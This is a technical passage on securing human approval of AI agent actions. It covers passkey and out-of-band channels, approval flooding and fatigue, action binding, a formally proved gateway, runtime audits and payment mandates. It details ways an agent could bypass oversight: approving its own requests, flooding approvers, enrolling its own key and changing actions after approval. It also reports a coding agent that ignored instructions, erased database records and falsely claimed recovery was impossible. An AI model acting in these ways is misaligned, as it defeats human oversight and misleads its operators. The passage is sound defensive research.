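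A passkey signature provides some evidence about a person, because the signed data include one flag for whether a user was present and another for whether the device verified the user. An agent cannot truthfully set either flag, so Ganesan's design replaces them with two others, one for "within the mandate" and one for "a human approved this action". The agent's side cannot assert the second on its own, because the request must also carry a signature from the person's own passkey over a hash of that request, and the service checks that signature.

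The person's flags are only as reliable as the device that sets them. Even if the agent can't access the phone, the flags show only that someone passed the phone's check, which a colleague who knows the PIN can do. To show that Ben approved a payment, a company has to establish that only Ben can unlock the phone that holds his key, and that no agent can enrol another key in his name.

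## Approval channels outside the agent's reach

Even if only Ben can unlock his phone, the gate still has to send him a question and receive his answer. An agent that can write that answer, or press the button that sends it, does not need Ben's key. The path between the gate and the approver therefore needs checking, as well as the credentials at either end.

### What makes a channel out-of-band

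A channel is out-of-band when it is separate from the one that carries the request. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) apply this idea to people logging in to online services. They define an out-of-band device as a physical device that the person possesses and controls, that the service can address individually, and that communicates securely with the service over a secondary channel. The primary channel is the login session.

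Both channels may end on the same device, but only if the device passes nothing from one to the other without the person's participation. A second app on the agent's host often fails this condition. Suppose the agent runs on the bookkeeper's laptop, under the bookkeeper's user account, and approval requests arrive in a messaging app on the same laptop. The agent may be able to approve its own request by reading the app's files, capturing its window or clicking its buttons. A text message to a phone has the same weakness if the phone copies its messages to the laptop. The second app meets the condition only if the operating system blocks the agent's access to it, for instance by confining the agent to a virtual machine with its own files and screen.

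NIST rules out email for out-of-band login because a password alone may open a mailbox and attackers can intercept or reroute messages. An agent with access to the mailbox could also click an approval link. An email that only announces a waiting request does little harm.

NIST's rules assume that the person logging in uses the primary channel. They require a short secret code to pass between the two channels, so the person types it either from the phone into the session or from the session into the phone. This is good evidence that the person holding the phone is also taking part in the session. In an approval step, however, the session often belongs to the agent. A code typed into the session goes straight to the agent, and a code copied out of it shows only that the person was looking at the agent's output. An approval channel for agents must meet the stricter condition that the agent can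 neither read it nor write to it.

Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos* that violates this condition. Two agents rightly distrusted an email that seemed to come from their owner. They then tried to verify the owner by asking the user of a Discord account to confirm their own identity, but the attacker might have controlled that account too.

### Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication

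Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard for asking a person for consent on one device when a program somewhere else needs it. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, give the examples of a bank teller who needs to authenticate a customer and a shopper who authorises a payment at a till with a smartphone. The program that wants consent is the client. The OpenID provider is the service that manages the person's login. An approval takes five steps:

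1. The client proves its own identity to the provider and sends a request directly, without going through the person's browser. The request lists the permissions it wants and includes exactly one hint about whom to ask, such as a phone number or an account name. It may also include a short message for the person.
2. The provider checks the request and returns an identifier for it, with an expiry time.
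3. The provider chooses a way to reach the person, authenticates them on their own device and asks them to approve or refuse.
4. The client learns the result. Depending on how it registered, it asks the provider repeatedly (poll), waits for a notice that the result is ready (ping), or receives the result itself (push).
5. If the person approved, the client receives an access token, an ID token that identifies the person, and sometimes a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens later.

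Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* recommends CIBA for agents and gives sample code in which the agent's own program is the client. The person's answer goes from the phone to the provider, so the agent cannot write it. But as the client, the agent writes the message and decides when and how often to ask. It also supplies the hint that identifies the approver, so an agent that can operate one approver's phone or account could choose to ask that approver. Only the client that made the request can collect the tokens, and only once, but the agent can then use the access token for anything the token permits. A refresh token could let one approval cover many later actions.

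CIBA has an optional defence against unwanted requests called a user code, a secret that the person gives to the client at the start of each request. The provider contacts the person only if the code is right. This works well against strangers who know someone's phone number, but less well against the person's own agent, because the person has to tell the agent the code. Fernandez and colleagues forbid clients to store the code, but a hostile agent would store it anyway.

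CIBA also lets the provider choose how to send the approval request to the person. Auth0 lists push notifications, email and text messages, and an agent can get into some of these much more easily than others. A firm that uses CIBA still has to check which channel its provider uses.

Auth0 argues that even a compromised agent cannot carry out sensitive actions without explicit approval, but this is true only if the service that performs the action rejects requests without the approval token. In the sample code, the wrapper that asks for approval before a trade is part of the agent's program. Someone who takes over the program can bypass the wrapper if the agent holds any other trading credential.

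Making the gateway the client avoids most of these problems. The gateway then chooses the approver, writes the message, keeps the token, and reports to the agent only whether the action ran. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a similar design, in which a separate approval application holds the credentials and reports the reviewer's decision. AWS also recommends a time limit, after which the system typically blocks the action if nobody has answered.

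### Passkey approval on a phone

W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the current version of the WebAuthn standard, describes how a passkey works in two stages. In the first, registration, the approver opens the approval site, which requests a new key from the phone. The phone checks a fingerprint, face or PIN, creates a private and a public key, and keeps the private one. The site stores the public key with the approver's account, so it matters a great deal who registers the first key.

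The second stage happens at every approval. In the design that Kodathala and colleagues built, it runs as follows:

1. The agent requests an action. The gateway stores the action and gives the agent only an identifier.
2. The approver opens the approval page on the phone. The page comes straight from the gateway and carries a challenge, a value that the gateway computes for this request alone from the action digest and other data.
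3. The phone's browser combines the challenge with the web address of the page. The result is the client data, C.
4. The phone checks the approver's fingerprint, face or PIN. It then signs C together with some data of its own, A, which includes the flags for user presence and user verification:

 σ = Sign(private key, A ‖ SHA-256(C))

5. The gateway uses the stored public key to check that σ fits A and C. It also checks that C contains the right challenge and the right address, and that the phone verified the user.
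6. The agent comes back with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored action.

An agent without the private key cannot compute σ. It cannot reuse an earlier σ, because that σ covers an earlier challenge. A fake approval page does not help either, because the browser and the phone let a page use the key only if the page belongs to the site that registered the key. NIST considers this method phishing-resistant, but not codes that people type, since an impostor can pass a typed code on to the real service.

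A passkey on a phone can still come within the agent's reach in two ways. First, the phone can act as an external key for a page open on a laptop. The signature then comes from the phone, but the laptop displays the page and passes on the challenge, so an agent that controls the laptop can interfere with both. The approval page therefore has to open on the phone itself. Second, many passkeys synchronise between a person's devices. If Ben's phone copies its passkeys to the laptop where his agent runs, the approving key is on that laptop too, even though he registered it on the phone. W3C describes passkeys that stay on one device, and NIST's highest assurance level prohibits keys that can leave the device. A firm would do well to require single-device passkeys for approvals.

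### What other channels leave within reach

Few approval steps use such a page. The table compares it with five more common methods.

| Method | What the agent cannot do alone | What stays within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | Nothing reliable | The question, the answer and the apparent identity of whoever answers |
| One-time code typed into the agent's session | Invent a valid code | The code once the person has typed it, and the choice of action to use it for |
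| Push prompt with an "approve" button | Press the button on the phone | When prompts arrive and how many |
| Hardware key plugged into the agent's machine | Copy the key, or sign without a touch | The screen the person reads and the request that goes to the key |
| Protected dialog on the agent's machine | Click or cover the dialog, as long as the operating system is sound | The dialog and the decision, if the agent takes over the machine |
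| Passkey page opened on a phone | Read, forge or give the answer | When requests arrive and how many |

An agent that can read the database of a service that checks one-time codes can also compute valid codes, because the service stores the same secret as the phone that generates them. A passkey service stores only public keys, which can't be used for signing.

A hardware key is a small device that signs when someone touches it. The touch is meant to stop malicious software on the computer from using the key unnoticed, and NIST treats it as evidence of authentication intent. The screen remains a weakness, as with the passkey on the laptop, because under W3C's specification the computer shows the prompts when the key has no display.

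The software that developers use to build agents often provides no better approval channel than the chat. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the frameworks in which agents execute, and judged from their designs that an agent could reach the approval mechanism in all nine that had one. This is usually because the function that asks for approval runs in the same process as the agent, so whoever takes over the agent can also supply the function's answer. A developer can fix this by moving the decision into a separate program on another machine, but has to do so deliberately.

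### Second device against protected dialog

A phone interrupts people and costs money, so a firm may wonder what it adds to a protected dialog on the agent's machine. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Kodathala and colleagues got the same results from both in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The two also matched in every comparison when the experiment replayed 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents.

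The three exceptions all involved attempts to extend a standing permission to a new recipient. Only the phone version offered standing permissions. With a simulated approver who reads the screen but misses some details, the attack's success rate fell from 20 percent to zero because the gateway itself blocked the new recipient. With an approver who sometimes approves without reading, the success rate rose from 30 to 70 percent because one careless approval also covered later actions.

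The experiment could not have shown a benefit from the phone. Let T be the event that the agent takes over the display of its host. While T has not happened, both settings show the same truthful screen to the same approver, so they should perform alike. The benefit of the phone is then

Pr(T) × [Pr(attack succeeds with the dialog | T) − Pr(attack succeeds with the phone | T)]

The simulated attacker never controlled the display, so Pr(T) is zero. The product is therefore zero whatever the value in the brackets, and more trials would not have changed that.

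The case for the phone therefore depends on how likely T is. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that the second device is worthwhile if the host may be compromised, or if the firm will later have to show the approval to an outsider, who can verify it using the phone's signature. The experiments had no human participants, so it is unknown whether people notice more or less on a separate device.

If the agent runs on a rented server, the bookkeeper's own laptop is outside its reach and can serve as the second device instead of a phone, provided that no agent runs on the laptop and the server holds no credentials for it. A phone can stop being a safe second device, for example if its owner installs an agent that can operate the phone's apps.

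### Approval by volume

A perfectly separate channel still lets the agent ask again. Suppose an approver wrongly approves each harmful request with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that the approver refuses all n requests is (1 − q)ⁿ, so

Pr(at least one approved) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An approver with q = 0.02 is very good, making one such mistake in 50. Even so, the agent has a 6 percent chance of success with three requests, 33 percent with 20, and 64 percent with 50.

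These numbers of requests are realistic. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven of the ten runtimes, and none of those seven limited requests within a run. In five of them, a single model turn produced 20 pending approvals. The team also tested a Microsoft approval module, which accepted 50 pending requests because its design leaves limits to the surrounding system.

Attackers already target ordinary logins by triggering prompt after prompt on someone's phone until the person approves one to make the prompts stop. Because of these attacks, NIST no longer accepts a prompt that asks the person only to compare two codes and tap "approve". It also advises services to limit how many push notifications they send between successful logins.

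The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built allows one waiting request per session and three per person, merges identical retries, accepts at most six calls a minute from each session, and locks a requester out after three refusals. These limits cut the success rate of flooding attacks on a simulated approver from 100 percent to between 45 and 60 percent. The figures are rough because each setting had only 20 trials. The 95 percent interval for the default limits runs from 39 to 78 percent.

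The formula helps to explain why the limits did not do more. A lockout after three refusals gives the agent three attempts. The simulation assumed that the approver misses some kinds of change, such as a slightly altered email address, 20 percent of the time. At that rate three attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, which is close to the measured result. A limit is valuable mainly when each decision is already reliable. To keep the total risk below p, the number of requests must satisfy

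n ≤ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

To keep the total risk of approving a harmful request at or below 5 percent, an approver with a 2 percent chance of approving each one (q = 0.02) can face at most two, while an approver with a 0.1 percent chance (q = 0.001) can face 51.

A gateway that limits the rate of requests also needs to limit the total, because six calls a minute still add up to 360 an hour. If the gateway counts refusals by session, an agent that can open new sessions gets a new allowance with each one. Under strict limits, however, an agent can fill the waiting slots and keep legitimate requests from getting through. NIST recognises a similar problem with logins, where an attacker's failed attempts can lock out the real user, and suggests waiting times that grow with each failure.

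The formula assumes that q stays constant, but a run of strange requests may make an approver suspicious, which lowers q, and a long run of ordinary ones may make the approver careless, which raises it. A lockout doesn't prevent this carelessness, because the approver has no reason to refuse ordinary requests. An agent could send many harmless requests before a harmful one without triggering the lockout.

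### Approval fatigue in people

Kodathala and colleagues assumed values for q, so evidence about real people must come from other work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure does not show how often users approve something dangerous.

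A test that Hyrax, a software site, attributes to Anthropic comes closer. Testers saw 1,053 dangerous commands among their prompts and blocked 143 of them, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which implies that q rose from roughly 0.83 to 0.95. At such rates, request limits hardly matter, because the first harmful request will probably succeed. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing manual review with an automatic mode. Other kinds of approver may also do much better.

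*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who do not work in software as they supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 excessive ones, or 40 percent. The rate ranged from 21 percent for a public post about the user's travels to 88 percent for a phone call to the airport. Some participants may have liked the extra help, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. Still, if q were 0.4, at least one of three requests would succeed 78 percent of the time. The participants spent about eight seconds on each decision, and the session was too short to show much about fatigue.

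*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file incidents involving agents and found that automatic approval played a part in 80. Some users had switched off the approval prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. People file such reports when something has gone wrong, so the share does not show how common automatic approval is, but it does show that a safeguard can fail because its users remove it.

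*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, which both build agents, identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability of action-by-action oversight. It also cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause this fatigue. Such attacks would combine the agent's control over the number of approval requests with the approver's declining attention.

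One response to approver fatigue is to ask less often. AWS recommends letting agents read data without approval and reserving the strictest approval for actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. In a simulation of tired approvers by Kodathala and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 35 percent of sessions when the gateway asked about everything and in 31 percent when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the successful attacks under the narrower policy came from actions that the gateway no longer asked about. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue, so the simulation does not settle how often to ask.

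Yan's results are a reason not to expect too much from reducing the number of prompts. A second group of participants set rules in advance, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. They approved 67 percent of the excessive actions that reached them. The participants with fewer prompts were clearly not more careful, although the groups are not strictly comparable because the rules determined which actions each person saw.

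Asking users to approve larger units of work may help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands. A gateway that stops asking after a long run of approvals takes a greater risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and is not by itself evidence that the user wants the system to decide next time.

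A firm can also measure q for its own approvers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person catches them. The gateway could insert harmful-looking requests that it will never carry out and count how many the approver accepts. To be 95 percent confident that q is below 0.02, the firm would need about 150 planted requests with no wrongful approvals, since 0.98¹⁵⁰ is just under 0.05. Planted requests also take up the approver's attention, so a firm that asks for few approvals will need months to reach that number.

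## Binding an approval to one exact action

Even when the bookkeeper reads a request carefully, the answer protects the firm only if the payment system applies it to that request alone. Banks had to deal with the same problem for human customers, because a one-time code by itself is not tied to a particular payment.

### Dynamic linking in European payment law

Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) ties a code to the amount and the payee, a rule called dynamic linking. Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once, and it must be impossible to forge a code or work out a new one from an old one. The bank must also protect the information that the payer sees.

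The regulation lets banks choose the technique. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has explained that the payer's own device does not have to compute the code, so a bank can comply without giving the customer a signature that an outsider could check.

Linking protects only the fields that someone chose to link. For a batch of payments, the regulation requires the code to be linked to the total and the payees. Suppose the bookkeeper approves a batch that pays 4,800 euros to a supplier and 200 euros to a courier. Swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the payees, so a code that met only this minimum would still be valid.

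Banks may skip the code for some payments, including those to payees on a customer's list of trusted beneficiaries. The customer has to authenticate to change the list, so a thief cannot avoid the code just by adding a payee. If a gate lets an agent pay certain suppliers without approval, the list of those suppliers needs the same protection.

A new EU payment law is close to adoption, and the European Parliament plans to vote on it on 14 December 2026. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), most of its provisions will not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

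### A standard description of the action

An agent can do harm through almost any detail of an action, such as an extra email recipient or the folder in which a command runs, so linking an approval to two fields is not enough. ASU (Agent Step-Up), the phone-based gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, links the approval to every argument. They don't claim the idea as their own, since several earlier designs also tie an approval to a digest of the action. ASU is useful here because they published a formal proof and tests with it.

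The gateway first puts each request into the standard form Δ. It turns file paths into full paths, lowercases email addresses, and stores each command as a list of words so that no other program reinterprets the text later. Each tool has a fixed list of arguments, and the gateway rejects any request that contains others. A request may include only one amount and one currency, so a second figure can't cause a check on the amount to give the wrong result.

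If the standard form is too sensitive to wording, two requests for the same action get different digests, and the gateway may refuse an action that the person approved. This is inconvenient but safe. Kodathala and colleagues found a small case of it in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the strongest design they tested from another developer. Three of five sample decimal numbers would get a different digest from a checking program written in another language.

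If the hashed data leaves out a detail such as the account number, approving one action also approves any other action that differs only in that detail. A stronger hash function would not help, because the gateway would still hash the same input for each action.

### How ASU ties a signature to one request

In ASU's passkey approval, the gateway stores the action, and the phone signs a challenge whose contents tie the signature to one request. The gateway runs the stored action when the agent returns with its identifier.

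The agent's only credential is a session token. The gateway's policy allows a request, refuses it or requires approval. If the request needs approval, the gateway gives it an identifier, id, and a random one-time value, n, called a nonce, and computes the challenge

 c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, h, id, n, g}))

The tag is a fixed label for this protocol. If the person also grants a standing permission, g is the digest of that permission. Otherwise, g is empty.

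The gateway keeps a valid signature as a receipt and marks the request "approved". Before it runs the stored Δ, it changes the status to "consumed".

The digest ties the signature to the action, and the identifier and nonce tie it to this one request, so if the firm owes the supplier 4,800 euros twice, the bookkeeper has to sign twice. The label prevents a signature made for some other purpose, such as logging in, from counting as an approval. JCS keeps the fields apart. If the gateway joined them end to end instead, "12" followed by "3" would produce the same text as "1" followed by "23", and one signature might be valid for two requests.

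The gateway must check that the request is marked "approved" and change it to "consumed" in a single indivisible operation, so that if two copies of the agent's message arrive at the same moment, only one can use the approval. The agent may send the arguments again, but the gateway uses them only to compare their digest with the approved one, and it runs nothing if the two differ.

When a service has to carry out the action itself, the gateway can issue a short-lived signed token that contains the digest, the service's name, an expiry time and a one-time number. The service has to check all of these and remember which numbers it has already seen, so part of the guarantee depends on the service.

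None of this takes enough computing time to justify leaving it out. On a laptop, the gateway took 3.5 milliseconds to answer a request that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to check a signature, not counting network delays or the time the person takes to decide.

### What happens when the payment changes

Suppose the bookkeeper has approved paying the supplier 4,800 euros for a particular invoice. The table shows how ASU and the minimum EU payment rules handle eight changes.

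| Change | Check that fails in ASU | Minimum EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| The amount becomes 8,400 euros | Digest | Code void |
| The money would go to another payee | Digest | Code void |
| The invoice number changes | Digest | Code still valid |
| The agent adds an argument that the payment tool does not have | Fixed list of arguments | Code void only if the amount or payee changes |
| The agent uses the approval again | Status is already "consumed" | Code already used |
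| The agent tries the signature on a second, identical request | Identifier and nonce | Code already used |
| The agent comes back after the approval has expired | Expiry time | Articles 4 and 5 set no expiry time for the code |
| The supplier cancels the invoice after the approval | None | Code still valid |

In the last row, the payment is exactly the one the bookkeeper approved, but the circumstances have changed. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, recommends including such circumstances in the description that the person approves. In one example, an agent requests approval to publish a quiz. The description contains a digest of the questions and two conditions: no student has attempted the quiz, and it is not yet public. The program checks both conditions again just before publishing, and if either no longer holds, it stops and prepares a new request.

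A payment description could likewise include the condition that the invoice is still open. The gateway would have to check this in a record the agent cannot edit. The invoice's status could still change between the check and the payment, but that interval would be much shorter than the time between approval and payment.

Exact binding also doesn't help with a series of payments that are each too small to need approval. ASU counts them together. By default, it requires approval again after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes, regardless of standing permissions. In the tests, splitting a large payment into small ones succeeded every time without such a limit and never with it.

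### The Tamarin proof

A test can show that one sequence of messages fails to get past the gateway, but an agent may try untested sequences. Kodathala and colleagues therefore modelled ASU in Tamarin, a program that proves statements about security protocols or finds attacks that refute them. Their proof covers any number of sessions.

The agent in the model is as hostile as the definition of independence assumes. It sees everything the gateway returns and every signature the phone makes, and it can send the gateway any message it can construct, but it cannot break the cryptography. This standard kind of attacker is called a Dolev-Yao adversary.

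A lemma is one statement about all possible runs of the protocol. The most important one for approval is

Δ runs under id at time t ⟹ the person approved Δ for id at some time s < t

Tamarin checked 53 lemmas in about three minutes, and all of them gave the expected result. The lemmas cover seven models, six of which are weaker designs that should fail in particular ways, so the results don't amount to 53 guarantees for ASU. Some lemmas confirm only that approved actions can run, which rules out a gateway that passes every safety check by never doing anything.

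The proof depends on three assumptions about people, keys and screens:

- the person decides from the trusted fields on the screen and not from the agent's explanation;
- enrolment is closed, meaning that only the owner of the phone can register the person's first key;
- the approval page is honest, meaning that it shows the same action that it asks the phone to sign.

Different guarantees need different assumptions.

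| What the proof establishes | Which of the three it needs |
|---|---|
| Each approval identifier leads to at most one execution | None |
| The person's phone signed the digest of every action that ran after approval | Closed enrolment |
| An outsider with the public key accepts a record only if the phone signed exactly that digest, identifier and permission | Closed enrolment |
| The person approved every action that ran after approval | All three |
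| A payment under a standing permission goes to the approved payee and does not exceed the approved amount | All three |

Kodathala and colleagues then removed one assumption at a time, and each time Tamarin found an attack. For example, if the bookkeeper relies on the agent's explanation, the agent can describe a payment of 5 to Alice while requesting a payment of 500 to an attacker. When the bookkeeper approves, the phone signs the digest of the 500 payment. The firm then has a valid signature for a payment the bookkeeper never meant to make, which could weaken the bookkeeper's position in a dispute.

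A dishonest page has a similar result. It can show the supplier's payment but send the phone a different one to sign. The action that runs still matches the signature, but the person never saw it. The agent cannot do this from its usual position, because ASU rejects the agent's token wherever the approval takes place. Assuming the page is honest therefore mainly means trusting whoever runs the gateway and its website.

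Open enrolment is worse because the agent can register its own key in the name of a person who has no key yet, then approve its own requests. The signatures are all valid, but the agent made them. Only the single-use guarantee in the table still holds. ASU tries to prevent this by requiring a one-time token to register a person's first key, and the firm has to deliver that token outside the agent's reach.

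The weaker designs show what each part of the protocol contributes. When Kodathala and colleagues removed the change to "consumed", only the single-use guarantee failed. When they replaced the passkey with a secret shared between the phone and the gateway, only the guarantee for outsiders failed, because the gateway could have produced the approval record itself. An approval that named a session instead of an action lost its links to both the signature and the person's decision.

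Tamarin's proof covers the model but not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement the gateway. The model assumes that the gateway is sound and that the agent cannot bypass it. It also assumes that two different actions never produce the same screen, which the team checked by testing the code. The model does not cover free-text fields that a standing permission leaves open.

Experiments with the actual program support the proof. Kodathala and colleagues tried four kinds of change after approval: altering the arguments, reusing the approval, extending a standing permission to a new recipient, and redirecting a file path. All four succeeded every time against approvals that named only a session, but never against ASU.

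### An audit of ten agent runtimes

The tools developers commonly use are less strict. Kodathala and colleagues wrote tests for nine of the ten runtimes in their audit and reviewed the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One runtime had no approval mechanism, and two had more than one, so the results fill twelve rows. For eight of these rows, the team could measure whether the approved action was the one that ran.

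| Result | Mechanisms | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Passed (3) | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's code approval, MCP's Python SDK | Neither resuming the paused run nor editing its saved state changed what ran |
| Partial (1) | Google ADK | Resuming the run could not change the action, but editing the saved state could |
| Failed (4) | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's tool-call hook | Ordinary features of the runtime could change the action after approval |

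The failures differ in severity, and the team rated CrewAI's as low. The risk also depends on who can resume a paused run. If only a trusted service can, an attacker may have no way to exploit the weakness. A system that lets the agent's own process resume the run has much less protection.

Five mechanisms also failed to enforce single use. After someone restored an earlier saved state of the run, an approval that had already been used could run the action a second time. These approvals had no nonce or expiry time of their own, so the restored run had no record of their use. The two mechanisms that passed this test require a new approval for every call.

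Installing a newer version does not guarantee a fix. An earlier report on changes after approval listed Agno versions up to 3.0.9 as affected. Kodathala and colleagues ran the same test on 3.0.10 and 3.1.3 and found that the action could still change after approval, although 3.1.3 had fixed a simpler form of reuse.

The team judged from the documentation and code that none of the runtimes produces an approval record that a third party could verify. The runtimes store the approval as an unsigned flag, so anyone who can edit the saved state can forge an approval. A firm that needs to show a customer or auditor what someone approved would have to add its own signatures.

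The audit covers each runtime's standard approval feature, and a careful developer can close several of these gaps. It does not cover Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor. The team wrote test procedures for those three but did not run them.

### Payment mandates and approval in advance

In ASU, the person normally approves one action. But a shopping agent may need to buy something while its owner is asleep, so the owner has to approve a range of purchases in advance. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supports both kinds of approval with signed statements called mandates. A checkout mandate covers the items and terms agreed with the merchant, and a payment mandate authorises payment for that checkout.

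Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate refers to one final purchase. An open mandate contains limits that the user sets before the agent has found a particular item, such as which merchants it may pay and how much it may spend. If S is the set of purchases that meet the signed limits, the guarantee changes from "only the approved purchase can go through" to

a purchase Δ goes through ⟹ Δ ∈ S

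The agent can make any purchase that an open mandate allows, so a sensible user judges the mandate by the worst of those purchases. For example, a mandate to spend up to 500 euros at any merchant authorises a 500-euro purchase from the worst merchant that accepts the protocol.

The user signs the mandate through what AP2's glossary calls a Trusted Surface, a secure interface that displays the mandate and contains no agent. AP2's specification also requires deterministic code to do the checking, even when an agent is responsible for the check. A mandate is useful only if it is compulsory. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) requires a merchant that has agreed to use AP2 to refuse any checkout without a signed mandate.

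When the user is absent, the signature on the final purchase may be the agent's. According to an explainer from Eco, a vendor, the user's open mandate contains the agent's public key, and the agent signs the closed mandate with the matching private key. Verifiers then check the purchase against the limits the user signed. Someone who reads only the closed mandate could easily mistake the agent's signature for the user's consent.

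In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, AP2's checks rejected every attempt to change the amount, payee or currency. Spending limits were less reliable, because a limit covers several purchases together only if the developer stores a running total and supplies it to the check. Without that total, two payments that were each below the limit both passed.

These protocols are still changing. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for passkeys. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes version 0.2, which added purchases made without the user present, as a pre-release. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), the alliance is developing AP2 together with Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a shared record of what users have approved.

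### Zero-knowledge proofs of policy compliance

A gate may also need to check a rule that depends on confidential information. For example, a firm may want to show that a payment is within an internal credit limit without revealing the limit. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, apply this to agents' requests. The agent publishes its identifier and a digest of the request, and proves that it knows private data for which

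- the agent's secret matches the identifier;
- the request matches the digest;
- the context matches a second digest;
- the request, the context and the agent's private attributes together satisfy the policy.

The proof is valid only for that request, so the agent cannot transfer it to another. In the prototype, making a proof took about 352 milliseconds and checking one took about 309, including program startup. The prototype does not yet cover the context.

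Such a proof is a different kind of evidence from a person's approval, because the agent produces it. That is acceptable for a mathematical statement, since the agent cannot prove a false one. But someone outside the agent's control has to vouch for the private attributes, for instance by signing them, and the policy has to check that signature. Otherwise the agent could prove compliance using attributes it made up. A valid proof may also authorise a harmful action if the policy is wrong.

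Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández are clear about a further gap. Let q_auth be the request in the proof and q_exec the request that actually runs. Then

the proof is valid ⇏ q_exec = q_auth

The proof is complete before the action starts, so it cannot control what happens afterwards. A suggested remedy is to use trusted hardware or verifiable records of execution. In ASU, the gateway that checks the approval also runs the stored action, which is simpler but requires everyone to trust the gateway. The two approaches could work together, with a zero-knowledge proof for the confidential rule and a person's signature for the decision.

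### Jing's benchmark of a complete gate

Some developers rely on telling the agent to ask before it acts. Slides from UT Austin describe a July 2025 case in which a user had repeatedly told a coding agent not to change anything. The agent had credentials for the live database and erased records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then said recovery was impossible, but the restore worked.

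Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, gave models from three families a system prompt that told them to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models judged 150 cases five times each and permitted 78 percent of the dangerous operations and 95 percent of the attempts to get around the rules. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, all five answers matched in only 49 to 71 percent of cases.

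These percentages overstate how often the models disobeyed, because Jing counted a model's request for confirmation as permission, on the grounds that an agent working alone would answer the request itself. One model asked for confirmation in about a third of its calls. The result is still a good argument against relying on the prompt, since asking for confirmation is useless if the agent can answer.

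Jing then built a gate outside the model and tested eight variants of it on 313 cases. The cases were 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous action, 31 attacks on the approval itself, and 32 deliberate faults. Five of the 122 disguised actions could never have run, so the main comparison uses the other 117. The table gives the results for five of the variants.

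| Variant | Disguised actions permitted, of 117 | Normal tasks refused, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Gate that matches the text of commands | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full gate with structured requests and audit | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| Full gate that also checks the exact file before it runs | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same gate with a sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

A sandbox is an operating-system restriction on what a program can access, regardless of who approved it. It accounted for 27 of the 106 disguised actions that the final variant stopped, about a quarter of the total improvement, and blocked three-quarters of those that the gate alone had let through. As with the prompts, Jing counted every request for human approval as granted. The 7.7 percent is therefore the rate without any protection from the approval step, and a good approver might reduce it further.

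Checking the exact file made no difference against disguised actions, but it raised the share of attacks on the approval that the gate blocked from 61 to 90 percent. An early version checked only the digest of the description, so the agent could get a file approved, change its contents and run it. Another version blocked only 78 percent of attempts to reuse an approval, until Jing made each approval single-use. Jing found both faults, and two others, by running the tests after design review had missed them.

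The figures for the sandbox come mostly from a model of how it should behave. When Jing ran 94 of the disguised actions against the real sandbox, 66 gave a clear result, and five of those, or 7.6 percent, took effect. The model had predicted a similar rate, 7.7 percent, but none of the five actions it predicted would take effect among the 94 was among the five that did. The similar rates therefore only weakly support the model.

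In a more convincing, direct comparison, Jing ran 88 of the actions with the sandbox on and again with it off. Turning it off allowed 45 actions that it had stopped, and blocked none that it had allowed. The real sandbox also failed to stop one action that deleted a file outside the permitted area.

The sandbox caused all six refusals of normal tasks. The gate's policy allowed work in some places where the sandbox blocked writing, so the gate approved tasks that the operating system then refused. Matching the two sets of permissions would probably prevent most of these refusals. With only 54 normal tasks, the true refusal rate could be from about 5 to 22 percent.

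## What the approver is shown and who wrote it

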